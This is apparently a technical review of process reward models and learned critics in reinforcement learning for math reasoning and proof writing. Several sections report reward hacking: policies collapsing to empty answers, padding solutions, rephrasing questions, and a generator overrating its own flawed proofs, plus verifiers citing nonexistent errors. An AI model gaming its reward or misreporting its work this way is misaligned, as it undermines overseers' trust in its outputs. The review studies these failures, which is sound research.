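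They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by its KL divergence, which compares the two sets of output probabilities. With *d* as the square root of this divergence, the true score under reinforcement learning closely followed

true score = d × (α − β × log d)

The true score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The size of the reward model barely affected α, so a larger model helped by lowering β. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is 1.36, at a divergence of about 7. Lowering β to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to a divergence of about 20. A modestly better reward model can therefore allow much more training before the true score starts to fall, but the score still peaks whenever β is above zero.

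Penalizing the policy for drifting from its starting point made the true score level off earlier but didn't raise the score reached at a given divergence, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. Gao, Schulman and Hilton caution that this may depend on their settings. Their 6-billion-parameter policy did not over-optimize more than their 1.2-billion-parameter one.

More training data for the reward model also helped, once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) extend the law to include the amount of preference data in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They tested their formula by choosing the best of several samples and by reweighting a policy's outputs. A 70-billion-parameter model supplied the true reward, and smaller models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters imitated it. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in performance.

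Neither law covers critics that label steps. The true score in the 2022 study declined smoothly, but several PRM runs failed within a few updates once the policy learned to give an empty or one-step answer. A curve fitted to the early part of such a run might not predict the failure.

### Updating the critic with the policy

A fixed critic can become outdated as the policy changes, but retraining it on new solutions with labelled steps is expensive. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents PRIME, a method that updates the critic without step labels, using only whether each solution's final answer is correct.

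PRIME's critic is a language model that starts as a copy of the policy. Its reward for each token comes from comparing its probability for that token with that of a frozen copy, the reference model:

reward for token t = β × log(critic's probability ÷ reference model's probability)

The sum of these rewards is the score for the whole solution. After the answer checker marks the policy's new solutions, training raises the score of the correct ones and lowers the score of the wrong ones. The formula then gives the token rewards without any step labels. If the critic gives "8" a probability of 0.6 where the reference model gives 0.2, and β is 0.05 as in the paper, the token's reward is 0.05 × log 3, or about 0.055. If the two probabilities are swapped, the reward is about −0.055.

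Cui and colleagues compared a fixed critic with one that was updated during training. Both started from a critic trained on 500,000 extra solutions. They measured how often each critic scored a right solution above a wrong one. The fixed critic was accurate at first but got steadily worse as the policy changed, while the updated critic improved, and training with it produced a better policy. A third critic, which started as a copy of the policy and initially gave every token a reward of zero, did best. Cui and colleagues suspect that learning only from the policy's own solutions worked better for this critic than the extra training data would have.

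PRIME adds these token rewards to the answer reward. After 240 updates, a 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 41.0% on seven sets of mathematics and programming problems, compared with 36.9% for a policy trained on the answer reward alone. Each update took 28% longer, but PRIME needed 40% as many updates to reach the same training reward. Using the critic only as a baseline for the answer reward worked less well than adding its rewards, which is consistent with the argument about shaping.

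It is less clear that the token rewards find mistakes. The loss is the same whether a wrong solution's total of −0.4 falls entirely on the faulty step or is spread evenly over four steps. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) makes this criticism, noting that the critic is trained to score complete solutions but then used to score partial ones. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which introduced this kind of critic, found that adding Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no further improvement. Those labels also come from final answers, so they may have contained little that the critic couldn't already learn.

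#### Later systems

*RL Tango* (2025) alternates between training the policy and training a generative critic. The critic gives a verdict on each step, then on the whole solution. Its reward depends on whether the verdict on the whole solution matches the answer check, and on the format of the critic's output. The policy's reward combines the answer check with the step verdicts, each worth 1/K or −1/K in a solution of K steps.

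The critic initially learned to call every solution incorrect, because most were. Giving more weight to the rarer correct solutions fixed this. Across three training algorithms, the system improved the average score on five sets of competition problems by 25.5% compared with training on the answer check alone. The researchers argue that sampled verdicts are harder to exploit than PRIME's fixed scores, but the answer check also helped prevent reward hacking throughout training.

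*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts PRIME's formula for agents by scoring a whole action instead of each token. Its critic learns from pairs of better and worse attempts, and its probabilities are compared with those of the policy's previous version. In a simulated online shop, this method had a success rate of 86.5%, compared with 81.5% for PRIME and 77.4% for the outcome reward alone. PRIME did as well early in training but then stalled and fluctuated sharply. In a single-run comparison, scoring each token gave 82.0% and scoring each action gave 89.1%, so very fine-grained rewards seem to add noise in long tasks.

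Liu and colleagues also tested social role-play, which has no answer key. In hard scenarios with GPT-4o as the partner, the goal score rose from 6.68 to 7.16 out of 10. This is an increase of about 7%, though the paper reports it as 48%.

An updated critic can correct its mistakes only if something more reliable marks the new solutions. PRIME and *RL Tango* check them against known answers. The role-play task relies on a model's judgement, so a critic trained on it will also learn the model's errors. DeepSeekMath-V2, a proof-writing system that retrains its verifier as its proofs improve, has the same problem.

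### Critics that report their own uncertainty

A critic could instead indicate which of its scores deserve less trust. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* introduces BetaPRM, which gives two numbers for each step. One is μ, the predicted chance of reaching the right answer, and the other is κ, which grows with the critic's confidence in that prediction. Together they give an uncertainty:

σ = √(μ × (1 − μ) ÷ (κ + 1))

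Suppose two steps have the same predicted chance, μ = 0.8, but κ is 3 for the first and 63 for the second. Then σ is 0.2 for the first step and 0.05 for the second, so subtracting σ from μ would give 0.60 and 0.75.

The critic learns both numbers from how many of 16 sampled continuations succeed. An ordinary PRM treats 12 successes out of 16 as a target of exactly 0.75. BetaPRM instead learns to give the observed count a high probability, and its training penalizes a confident wrong prediction more than an uncertain one.

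On four sets of problems with images, using the uncertainty to choose among 16 solutions raised average accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points over an ordinary PRM, depending on the underlying model. A second method stops sampling once one solution is reliably ahead, which used up to a third fewer tokens than always sampling 16 solutions.

The paper tests BetaPRM only while a fixed model answers questions. As a training reward, μ − σ would discourage a policy from exploiting scores to which the critic assigns high uncertainty. It would not help when the critic assigns low uncertainty to a wrong score, and uncertainty estimates learned from ordinary solutions may not be reliable on the strange ones that training produces. In the Qwen2.5-7B runs, uPRM gave unfinished answers scores of 0.94 to 0.99, which show no sign of uncertainty.

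### Can tests before training predict success?

None of these studies establishes an accuracy above which a critic is safe to train on, and some results are evidence against such a threshold. The table compares critics' average scores for finding first errors on ProcessBench with the results of training policies on rewards from those critics alone. The reward was the lowest step score or an approximation of it.

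| Critic | ProcessBench (balanced F1) | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | A 1.5-billion-parameter model | Empty answers within 100 updates |
| Cheng and colleagues' critic | 57.5 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Accuracy fell after about 270 updates |
| uPRM | 48 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Finished all 532 updates |
| uPRM | 48 | Qwen2.5-7B | Hacked after about 100 updates |

The most accurate critic failed early, while the least accurate one lasted longest. But the first run also used much harder problems and a weaker policy, so this doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. The last two rows of the table use the same critic, so no threshold based on the critic alone could distinguish them.

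Ranking tests are no better at predicting which critics will withstand training. When the EPFL researchers used ten critics to choose the best of eight solutions, each critic's average accuracy was between 60.0% and 60.8%. uPRM scored 60.1% and the human-label critic 60.0%, although they behaved very differently in training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had expected reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons to be equally robust, but found only weak evidence for this.

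Measurements on the policy's own responses are more promising. Across Razin and colleagues' six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. Averaging variance with accuracy raised the correlation to 0.94. Six models are very few, and one of them, designed to be accurate but to train the policy slowly, strongly affects the accuracy correlations. These measurements also predict only early progress and don't show how long a critic will withstand training.

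The kind of mistake may matter as well. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, argue that accepting wrong work does more harm than rejecting right work. They prove that if a critic accepts every right solution and a share *a* of wrong ones, choosing among ever more samples succeeds at most

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × a)

of the time, where *p* is the share of samples that are right. If p is 0.2, the ceiling is 45% when a is 0.3 and 71% when a is 0.1. Rejecting right solutions only slows the search if the critic never accepts a wrong one. Real critics make both mistakes, and then false rejections lower the ceiling too. In the second example, rejecting half of the right solutions would reduce it from 71% to 56%.

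The new training method cut the share of wrong steps that a critic accepted on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%, but raised the share of right steps it rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy scored 42.5% on GSM8K when trained with the new critic as its reward, compared with 31.2% with the old one. On the other five test sets, the policy trained with the new critic scored higher on two and slightly lower on two, and both policies scored zero on one. The comparison doesn't include the untrained policy's score, so we can't tell whether training with either critic improved the policy.

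A test that takes less compute is to score responses that should earn little, such as an empty answer or a correct opening step with nothing after it, and compare their scores with those of the policy's real attempts. This would have revealed, before training began, that the human-label critic gave empty answers a score of 0.65. But uPRM would probably have failed the test too, even for the two Qwen2.5-Math policies that it trained without trouble. The test can find a response worth exploiting, but whether the policy learns to exploit it also depends on how often it writes similar responses before training.

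## Do step labels help when the final answer can be checked?

Researchers already know the right answer to most mathematics problems used in training, so a critic is useful only if it adds something to the answer check. Testing this requires comparing a policy trained with an answer checker and step labels to one trained with the checker alone. An improvement over the untrained model is weak evidence that the labels help, because the checker alone might have produced it. In 2024, Gao and colleagues found that their repaired step rewards added less than a percentage point over training with the checker alone.

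### Early results

*Math-Shepherd* trained policies with a critic that had learned from sampled continuations. PPO normally gives one reward at the end of a solution, but the paper's "step-by-step PPO" gave the critic's score as a reward at the end of every step. This raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. PPO with a single learned score per solution reached 81.8% and 31.3%, so the step rewards added about 2 points. Because that baseline also used a learned model to judge outcomes, the experiment didn't compare the critic with an answer check.

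*DeepSeekMath* made a similar comparison, using GRPO to train a 1.3-billion-parameter policy. Process rewards beat outcome rewards, and learned models again supplied both. Setlur and colleagues reported the gain as 1–2% and noted that such results had raised doubts about whether automatically labelled critics were useful at all.

### Rewarding progress

They blamed the small gains on what the critics had learned to predict, and proposed rewarding progress instead. In training, they add it to the outcome reward, so the credit for a step is

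credit = policy's chance of success after the step + α × change in the prover's chance of success

where α sets the weight of the second term. Outcome rewards already supply the first term on average, because the share of right answers among solutions containing a step estimates it.

The prover has to differ from the policy. Suppose the policy were its own prover. Its chance of success before a step does not depend on which step it writes next, so subtracting that chance acts as a baseline and leaves the average update unchanged. The rest of the second term duplicates the first, so the policy learns only what the outcome reward would have taught it.

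One simple prover runs the same policy K times and succeeds if any attempt does. If the policy succeeds with probability p, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. The table shows the gap between each prover's probability of success after a good step and after a bad step, for an invented hard problem and an invented easy one.

| Policy's chance after the good step and the bad step | Gap for the policy | Gap with 4 attempts | Gap with 32 attempts |
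|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| 0.80 and 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Extra attempts increase the difference on the hard problem and remove it on the easy one. Setlur and colleagues prove a related result for an idealised policy update that uses exact values. The policy's guaranteed improvement is larger when the prover's progress varies more across the policy's possible next steps, and smaller when the prover and the policy rank those steps in opposite orders. The prover's accuracy does not appear in this bound, which is why a weak prover can help a stronger policy.

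In a toy task where progress could be measured exactly, a policy rewarded for progress learned to produce a hidden sequence in under 1,000 iterations, while one trained on outcome rewards alone took more than 10,000. Setlur and colleagues used learned critics to train Gemma 2 policies of 2 and 9 billion parameters on mathematics. Both finished more than 7 points ahead of policies trained on outcome rewards. The smaller one matched its baseline in about a sixth of the iterations, not counting the sampling needed to train the critic. The best prover for both policies was the 2-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning. Both policies soon surpassed it, but the critic trained on its progress continued to help.

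Training failed badly when each step was rewarded for a strong prover's chance of success after it, rather than for how much the step changed that chance. The policy learned only to rephrase the question, because the prover could still solve the problem from there.

### Problems that the policy never solves

A critic can help most on problems where every sampled answer is wrong, since the checker then gives them all a reward of zero. After one pass of GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, Agrawal and colleagues found that every attempt still failed on 280 training problems in GSM8K and 2,969 in MATH.

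VeriGate uses the PRM only when every answer in a group is wrong. Each step's credit is then its own PRM score plus the scores of all later steps. VeriGate normalizes these credits by subtracting their mean across all the steps in the group and dividing by their standard deviation. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, VeriGate is identical to GRPO.

Two wrong solutions to the pen problem might have step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.7 for the first and 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 for the second. The first solution's credits are then 2.5, 1.6, 0.8 and 0.7, which become advantages of about +2.16, +0.99, −0.05 and −0.18. Every step of the second solution gets a negative advantage. Training therefore favours the sound opening steps of the first solution, which was nearly right.

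The method still adds up scores, which Gao and colleagues' policy exploited by padding its solutions. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages stay the same if the policy shifts or scales all the credits for a problem equally. The proof doesn't cover padding one solution, because that changes only that solution's credits.

They trained on MATH and tested on six sets of problems. These are the averages for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy:

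| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.8 |
| Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO | 26.6 |
| Critic's score for the whole solution, on every problem | 10.0 |
| Critic's score for the whole solution, only when all answers fail | 26.7 |
| Step credits on every problem | 21.7 |
| Step credits without later scores, only when all answers fail | 25.3 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

VeriGate beat GRPO by 3.0 points, but it beat the better checker-only method by 1.2. Giving each step its own credit added 1.1 points over a single score per solution, and restricting the critic to unsolved problems mattered much more. At 7 billion parameters, VeriGate averaged 43.6% and GRPO 42.0%.

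Another experiment used only the 2,969 unsolved MATH problems. The policy trained with VeriGate averaged 24.7% on the test sets and the one trained with GRPO averaged 14.9%, a much larger difference. However, the share of right answers on the hard problems stayed close to zero with both methods. The VeriGate policy may have picked up general habits, such as finishing its solutions in the expected form, without learning to solve those problems. The comparison doesn't include the untrained model, so GRPO may also have left the policy's average unchanged.

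### Scoring every solution

Other methods use the critic on all problems. Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, add a step's score to the result of the answer check:

advantage = (step score − 0.5) ÷ 0.289 + (answer reward − group mean)

The constants are the mean and standard deviation of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The answer reward is 1 or −1, with a deduction for long solutions. In a group where half the answers are correct, a step that scores 0.9 gets an advantage of about 2.4 in a correct solution and 0.4 in an incorrect one. A step that scores 0.1 gets about −0.4 in a correct solution and −2.4 in an incorrect one.

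On MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, the results were:

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the answer check | 61.2 | 69.8 |
| Answer check plus the average step score | 64.0 | 71.0 |
| PURE's minimum rule | 64.2 | 71.4 |
| PRPO | 64.4 | 72.0 |

The method in the second row uses the critic but gives every token in a solution the same reward, so it does not distinguish between steps. PRPO solves two more of the 500 problems than this method with the smaller policy, and five more with the larger. Nearly all of the smaller policy's gain therefore comes from using the critic, rather than from rewarding steps differently.

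PRPO is also fragile. It divides each solution at up to five points where the policy was least certain of the next token. Accuracy fell to 29.8% when Ding and colleagues cut the solutions into equal pieces instead, and to 2.4% when they cut them at random. In another variant, they measured the mean and spread of the step scores during training instead of using fixed values. Accuracy reached 64.0%, then dropped to almost zero from the sixth pass through the data. The reward in all of these runs included an answer checker, but it didn't prevent the drops in accuracy.

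*CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary language models as critics without training them for the job. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was the critic for Qwen policies, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct was the critic for Llama policies. The critic reads a whole solution and lists its wrong steps. Each token gets a reward of 2 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus 1 in either case if the token belongs to a wrong step.

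This also lets the policy learn when every answer is wrong. If all four sampled pen solutions contain the same faulty third step, the critic lists only that step, and the steps are equally long, the mean reward is −0.25. The faulty step then gets an advantage of −1.73, and the other steps get +0.58.

A single critique is often wrong, so the critic can also judge each solution four times. The table gives average accuracy on three or four sets of mathematics problems. In the second-to-last column, a step counts as wrong if at least two of the four critiques list it, and in the last column only if all four do.

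| Policy | Answer check only | One critique | Two of four | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 13.4 | 13.9 | 13.9 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3-3B | 21.6 | 20.6 | 23.7 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.8 | 29.9 | 30.1 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 34.4 | 34.8 | 33.7 |

With four critiques, the method beat the answer check on every policy, by 0.4 to 3.6 points. Xie and colleagues found no consistent gain when a language model judged only whether the solution was right overall, so the improvement seems to come from the verdicts on steps and not merely from using a large model. But with a penalty of 5 for wrong steps instead of 1, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy averaged 26.2%, below its result with the answer check alone.

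The gains are uneven across test sets. The best result for Llama-3-3B depends on AMC23, where accuracy rose from 16.9% to 26.8%. On the other three sets together, the policy trained with the critic did slightly worse than the one trained without it.

### Grading solutions that are already right

Groups that contain only right answers become more common as a policy improves. *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% during the training of a 7-billion-parameter policy.

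Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, use step labels to grade these right answers. The method has two stages, and only the second uses a critic. In it, GPT-4.1-mini sorts the steps of every right solution into five kinds, and a wrong solution earns 0. The reward for a right solution with n steps is

reward = u × (1 − 0.05m) × (1 − 0.2d) × (1 − 0.25v) × (1 − 0.4e) ÷ (1 + 0.5 × ln(n + 1))

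Here u is the share of useful steps, m of routine calculation, d of repetition, v of needless retreats from sound reasoning, and e of errors. The pen solution reaches the right answer through two mistakes. If the critic labels both as errors and the other two steps as useful, the solution gets 0.22. A flawless solution with four useful steps gets 0.55, while an answer checker gives both solutions 1.

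The paper reports an improvement over GRPO of up to 11.2 points, averaged over four test sets. Most of it comes before the critic is involved:

| Policy and training | GRPO | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, DAPO-Math problems | 55.8 | 65.9 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, Big-Math problems | 53.6 | 62.4 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, DAPO-Math, GSPO algorithm | 61.6 | 66.0 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, DAPO-Math problems | 26.1 | 30.4 | 32.1 |

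Stage 2, which used the critic, added between 0.5 and 2.4 points of accuracy. It also shortened the 8-billion-parameter policy's solutions, by 16% with DAPO-Math and 4% with Big-Math. The small accuracy gains may not all come from the step labels, because no run continued from stage 1 with the answer check alone, and stage 2 allowed solutions twice as long as stage 1 did.

Some forms of critic feedback can also make the policy worse. The policy's average accuracy was 65.9% when stage 2 began. It fell to 64.0% when Liu and colleagues replaced the step labels with one overall grade, and to 60.9% when they left out the penalties for poor steps.

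Tan and colleagues got a sizeable gain from one grade per solution, but only after another method made almost no difference. A judge with a reference solution graded the reasoning as 0, 0.5 or 1. Multiplying the answer reward by this grade gave the 7-billion-parameter policy a peak of 46.7% on OlympiadBench, compared with 46.3% for the answer check alone. The peak rose to 51.3% when they instead computed a separate advantage for the grade, using only the correct solutions, and added it to the usual advantage.

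Suppose a group has two wrong solutions, one sound right solution and one right solution with minor flaws. Multiplying gives rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 0.5, and GRPO turns the last two into advantages of 1.51 and 0.30. With separate advantages, they are 2 and 0. The policy is no longer encouraged to write the flawed solution, and the wrong solutions no longer shrink the gap between the two right ones. Some attempts to combine critics with answer checks may therefore have failed because of how they combined the scores, not because the critic had nothing to add. However, PAPO's grades are not step labels, and nobody has run the same comparison with step labels.

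### Step rewards without a critic

The first stage of SCOPE-RL suggests roughly what more reliable feedback on intermediate work could achieve. A teacher model that knows the answer to a hard problem splits the problem into smaller questions, usually three or four, whose answers a program can check. The policy sees the questions but not their answers, and it earns partial credit for each correct answer before its first mistake.

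The smaller questions are hints, so Liu and colleagues tested how much of the gain came from the rewards. On DAPO-Math, showing the questions but rewarding only the final answer gave 57.6%, compared with 55.8% for GRPO. Rewarding every correct smaller answer separately gave 60.2%, and rewarding only the correct answers before the first mistake gave 65.9%. Most of the gain over GRPO therefore came from the intermediate rewards.

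In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) compared different mixtures of step and answer rewards. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on GSM8K, whose reference solutions show each calculation. A step earned a reward if its result matched the expected one.

| Weight on steps | Weight on final answer | Accuracy on GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 53.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3 |
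| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 63.7 |

Step rewards alone beat answer rewards alone by 10 points. But the last calculation in a reference solution usually produces the final answer, so the step rewards include much of the answer check. The dip at a weight of 0.1 is evidence against the idea that a few step rewards can only help. Palandye and colleagues suspect that the two signals conflict. Each row comes from a single training run, so the dip may also be chance. If it is, chance could also explain part of the 10-point gap.

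These rewards come from an answer key for the intermediate steps. Critics are most useful when no such key exists, but methods that depend on them have produced smaller gains.

### Is it harder to learn from outcomes?

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, step rewards do not have an overwhelming advantage over outcome rewards on long solutions. This holds even though the number of possible solutions grows exponentially with the number of steps, and an outcome reward gives only one number for each solution tried.

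The paper assumes that each step has a true reward and that the outcome is the sum of these rewards. It shows that a learner who sees only the sum needs more data than one who sees every step reward, by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps. The sums are informative because solutions share steps. If two solutions differ in only one step, the difference between their totals gives information about that step's reward. With enough varied solutions, a learner can estimate the step rewards from the totals.

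The main assumption is coverage, which means that the data must include enough examples of the situations and steps that a good policy would encounter. This is hard to satisfy on problems that the policy never solves, because its samples might all lack the decisive step. The learner must also be able to represent the true rewards.

Step labels could still be useful in practice, even if the theorem holds. The polynomial factor can be large. If it were the square of the number of steps, a 50-step solution would need 2,500 times as much data. The theorem is about the amount of data, not computation, and it doesn't guarantee that GRPO uses outcomes well. It also doesn't cover a critic that mislabels steps, because it compares against correct step rewards.

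Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also prove that using progress measured with any prover as the step reward leaves the best policy unchanged, because of the same cancellation as in potential-based shaping. This agrees with Setlur and colleagues' finding that the choice of prover affects how fast a policy learns.

### How well do the gains hold up?

Some headline figures are relative percentages, which make small changes look large. Agrawal and colleagues report that VeriGate brought average relative gains of about 20% for the smaller policy and 12% for the larger one, but accuracy rose by 3.0 and 1.6 points. On AIME 2024, the larger policy solved one more problem out of 30, going from 6.67% to 10%. That counts as a 50% relative gain and accounts for about 8 points of the 12% average.

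Results on contest sets this small are also noisy. In one test by Ding and colleagues, the policy trained with GRPO solved 37.9% of AIME 2025 problems at least once in 32 attempts, but only 27.6% in 64 attempts. More attempts can't make a policy less likely to succeed, so the 10-point drop must come from chance or from how they ran the test. Most gains from critics are smaller than this drop, and few of these papers repeat their training runs with different random seeds.

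Several baselines look weak. Tan and colleagues measured 67.3% on MATH-500 for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B before GRPO and 80.2% after. The best 7-billion-parameter policies in VeriGate and CAPO, which started from other versions of the same model, reached 62.3% and 63.4%. In CAPO, GRPO didn't improve on the supervised fine-tuning before it. PRPO's baseline for Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 69.8% on MATH-500, but the same model reached 80.1% when trained with the answer check in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. Prompts and length limits differ between these tests. Still, the gaps of more than 10 points between baselines are much larger than the 2 to 4 points that the critics added, and a critic might add less to a well-tuned run.

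The runs with critics also used more computation. PRPO's critic raised the time per update from 47 to 81 seconds and occupied eight GPUs of its own. For the smaller policy, Ding and colleagues used the GRPO checkpoint from the second pass through the data and the PRPO checkpoint from the eighth. For the larger policy, they used the ninth pass for GRPO and the fourth for PRPO, so longer training can't explain PRPO's gain there. In CAPO, reading a solution with the 72-billion-parameter critic takes about ten times as much arithmetic as writing it with the 7-billion-parameter policy. Spending that computation on more samples per problem would also leave fewer groups without a right answer, but the main comparisons don't include a baseline that does this.

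The choice of Qwen models raises another doubt. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little or nothing from random rewards. The researchers concluded that training had brought out habits the Qwen models already had, such as reasoning in code, rather than teaching them anything new. They attributed the effect to GRPO's limit on each update, which can favour responses that are already likely even when the rewards carry no information.

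This doesn't directly explain the gains from critics, because the baseline with the answer check should benefit from it too. But step labels produce updates on problems where the answer check produces none, and on a Qwen model those extra updates might help even if the labels were meaningless. There is some evidence against this explanation. Random rewards did not improve the fine-tuned policy that Rahman and colleagues trained, and PRPO's random step boundaries ruined a Qwen model. The progress rewards also worked on Gemma, and CAPO with four critiques improved both Llama policies, though by as little as 0.4 points. A direct test would train the policy with step labels shuffled at random among its steps. The main comparisons for VeriGate, PRPO, CAPO and SCOPE-RL don't include this test.

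## Can critics train a policy when there is no answer to check?

Proofs are the main test, because the problem already states the conclusion, so an answer checker has nothing to compare. Since late 2025, three teams have trained proof-writing models on the verdicts of language-model critics and published their methods. All three produced strong provers, but they gave the policy one score for each proof and did not reward steps separately.

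### DeepSeekMath-V2

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier to judge proofs and a generator to write them. An earlier DeepSeek model first wrote proofs for 17,503 contest problems, and mathematical experts graded a sample of the proofs. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal flaw.

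The verifier learned by reinforcement learning to reproduce these grades without a reference solution. Its prompt asks it to go through the key steps and any doubtful ones, explain whether each is right, and then score the proof. Its reward was

reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|)

where format is 1 if the response has the required parts and 0 otherwise. If the experts gave a proof 0.5, the verifier earns 1 for answering 0.5, and 0.5 for answering either 0 or 1.

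This reward doesn't depend on the analysis, so the verifier can earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and citing an error that doesn't exist. A generator that tried to fix that error would be working on the wrong step.

To prevent this, experts also graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and DeepSeek trained a meta-verifier to predict those grades. The meta-verifier checks whether the reported issues exist and whether they justify the score. DeepSeek then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so inventing an issue could reduce the reward to zero. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were just as accurate as before. But both quality figures come from the meta-verifier, whose grades the verifier had been trained to raise, so the true improvement may be smaller.

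Kong and colleagues give independent evidence that the problem is common. Across 11 models, balanced F1 fell by an average of 9 points when a verdict counted only if its explanation also agreed with the experts'. They trained their own verifier with a similar reward, but their meta-verifier could compare each explanation with an expert's notes on the same proof. DeepSeek's meta-verifier has no such notes.

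#### The generator's reward

The generator writes a proof and then grades it. When DeepSeek first tried this, the generator tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. The reward therefore covers both parts:

reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score)

The verifier supplies the proof score. The self-assessment score is 1 minus the gap between the generator's grade and the verifier's, multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade for the generator's analysis. If the analysis gets full marks, the rewards are:

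| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The policy earns some reward for admitting that a proof failed, though much less than for a correct proof. This gives GRPO a signal even when every proof in a group fails. If the policy admits the flaws in one of four failed proofs and claims the other three are correct, the response with the admission gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. But the advantage applies to the whole response, so the failed proof becomes more likely along with the admission.

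#### Labelling without people

As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find and expert grading became slower. DeepSeek replaced it with an automatic procedure:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof several times.
2. For every analysis that reports a problem, the meta-verifier judges several times whether the problem is real, and the majority decides.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive this check, the proof gets that score.
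4. If no reported problem survives, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are thrown away.

This procedure supplied all the new labels in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with expert judgement but don't give an agreement rate.

Repeating the analysis helps only with errors that the verifier sometimes catches. If each analysis had an independent 10% chance of finding an error, 64 analyses would all miss it about 0.1% of the time. If the verifier never catches an error, the flawed proof gets a label of 1, and the next verifier learns to accept similar proofs.

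#### Results

The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. At the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four and earned partial credit on another. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Experts graded the proofs.

These results depended on a very large search. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 analyses before any revision. It then used the analyses to revise the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses. Shao and colleagues also tested single attempts on 91 easier problems, where the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category, but their own verifier did the grading. They don't report how the generator performed before it was trained on the verifier's scores, so we don't know how much that training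 contributed.

The system is good evidence that a critic can supply the reward for proofs. It is much weaker evidence for step rewards, because the verifier reads the steps but gives each proof only one score. Using a single score may be part of why training worked, since it shouldn't reward the padding and empty answers that ruined many PRM runs.

### Training a small model with grading schemes

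DeepSeekMath-V2 has 685 billion parameters. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters and made grading easier for the critic by giving it a grading scheme for each problem. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the schemes for about 5,000 olympiad problems. In one example, a proof earns 1 point for an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it repeats. The scheme also lists claims that earn nothing and flaws that cap the grade.

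Qu and colleagues chose a grader by measuring how well each candidate compared different solutions to the same problem. They subtracted the problem's average grade from each solution's grade, then compared the results with those from reference grades. A grader that scores every solution exactly one point too high gets a perfect result on this test, which is reasonable because GRPO also subtracts the group's average.

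On 438 solutions graded by people, GPT-OSS-20B was off by an average of 1.21 points on a seven-point scale when the prompt demanded strict adherence to the grading scheme, compared with 1.36 to 1.57 for four other prompts. A larger grader was only slightly more accurate. On problems like those used in training, with Gemini 3 Pro's grades as the reference, GPT-OSS-20B was off by 1.19 points and GPT-OSS-120B by 1.16. Also showing the smaller model a reference proof made it slightly less accurate. The team chose the smaller model because it was faster. Since its average error was more than one point, the policy learned from a fairly noisy reward.

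The points from the scheme add up to one grade per proof, and the paper says it doesn't use process rewards. The model first learned to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, then learned from the grades by GRPO. The table also shows results for the finished model with a search that generates and combines many attempts.

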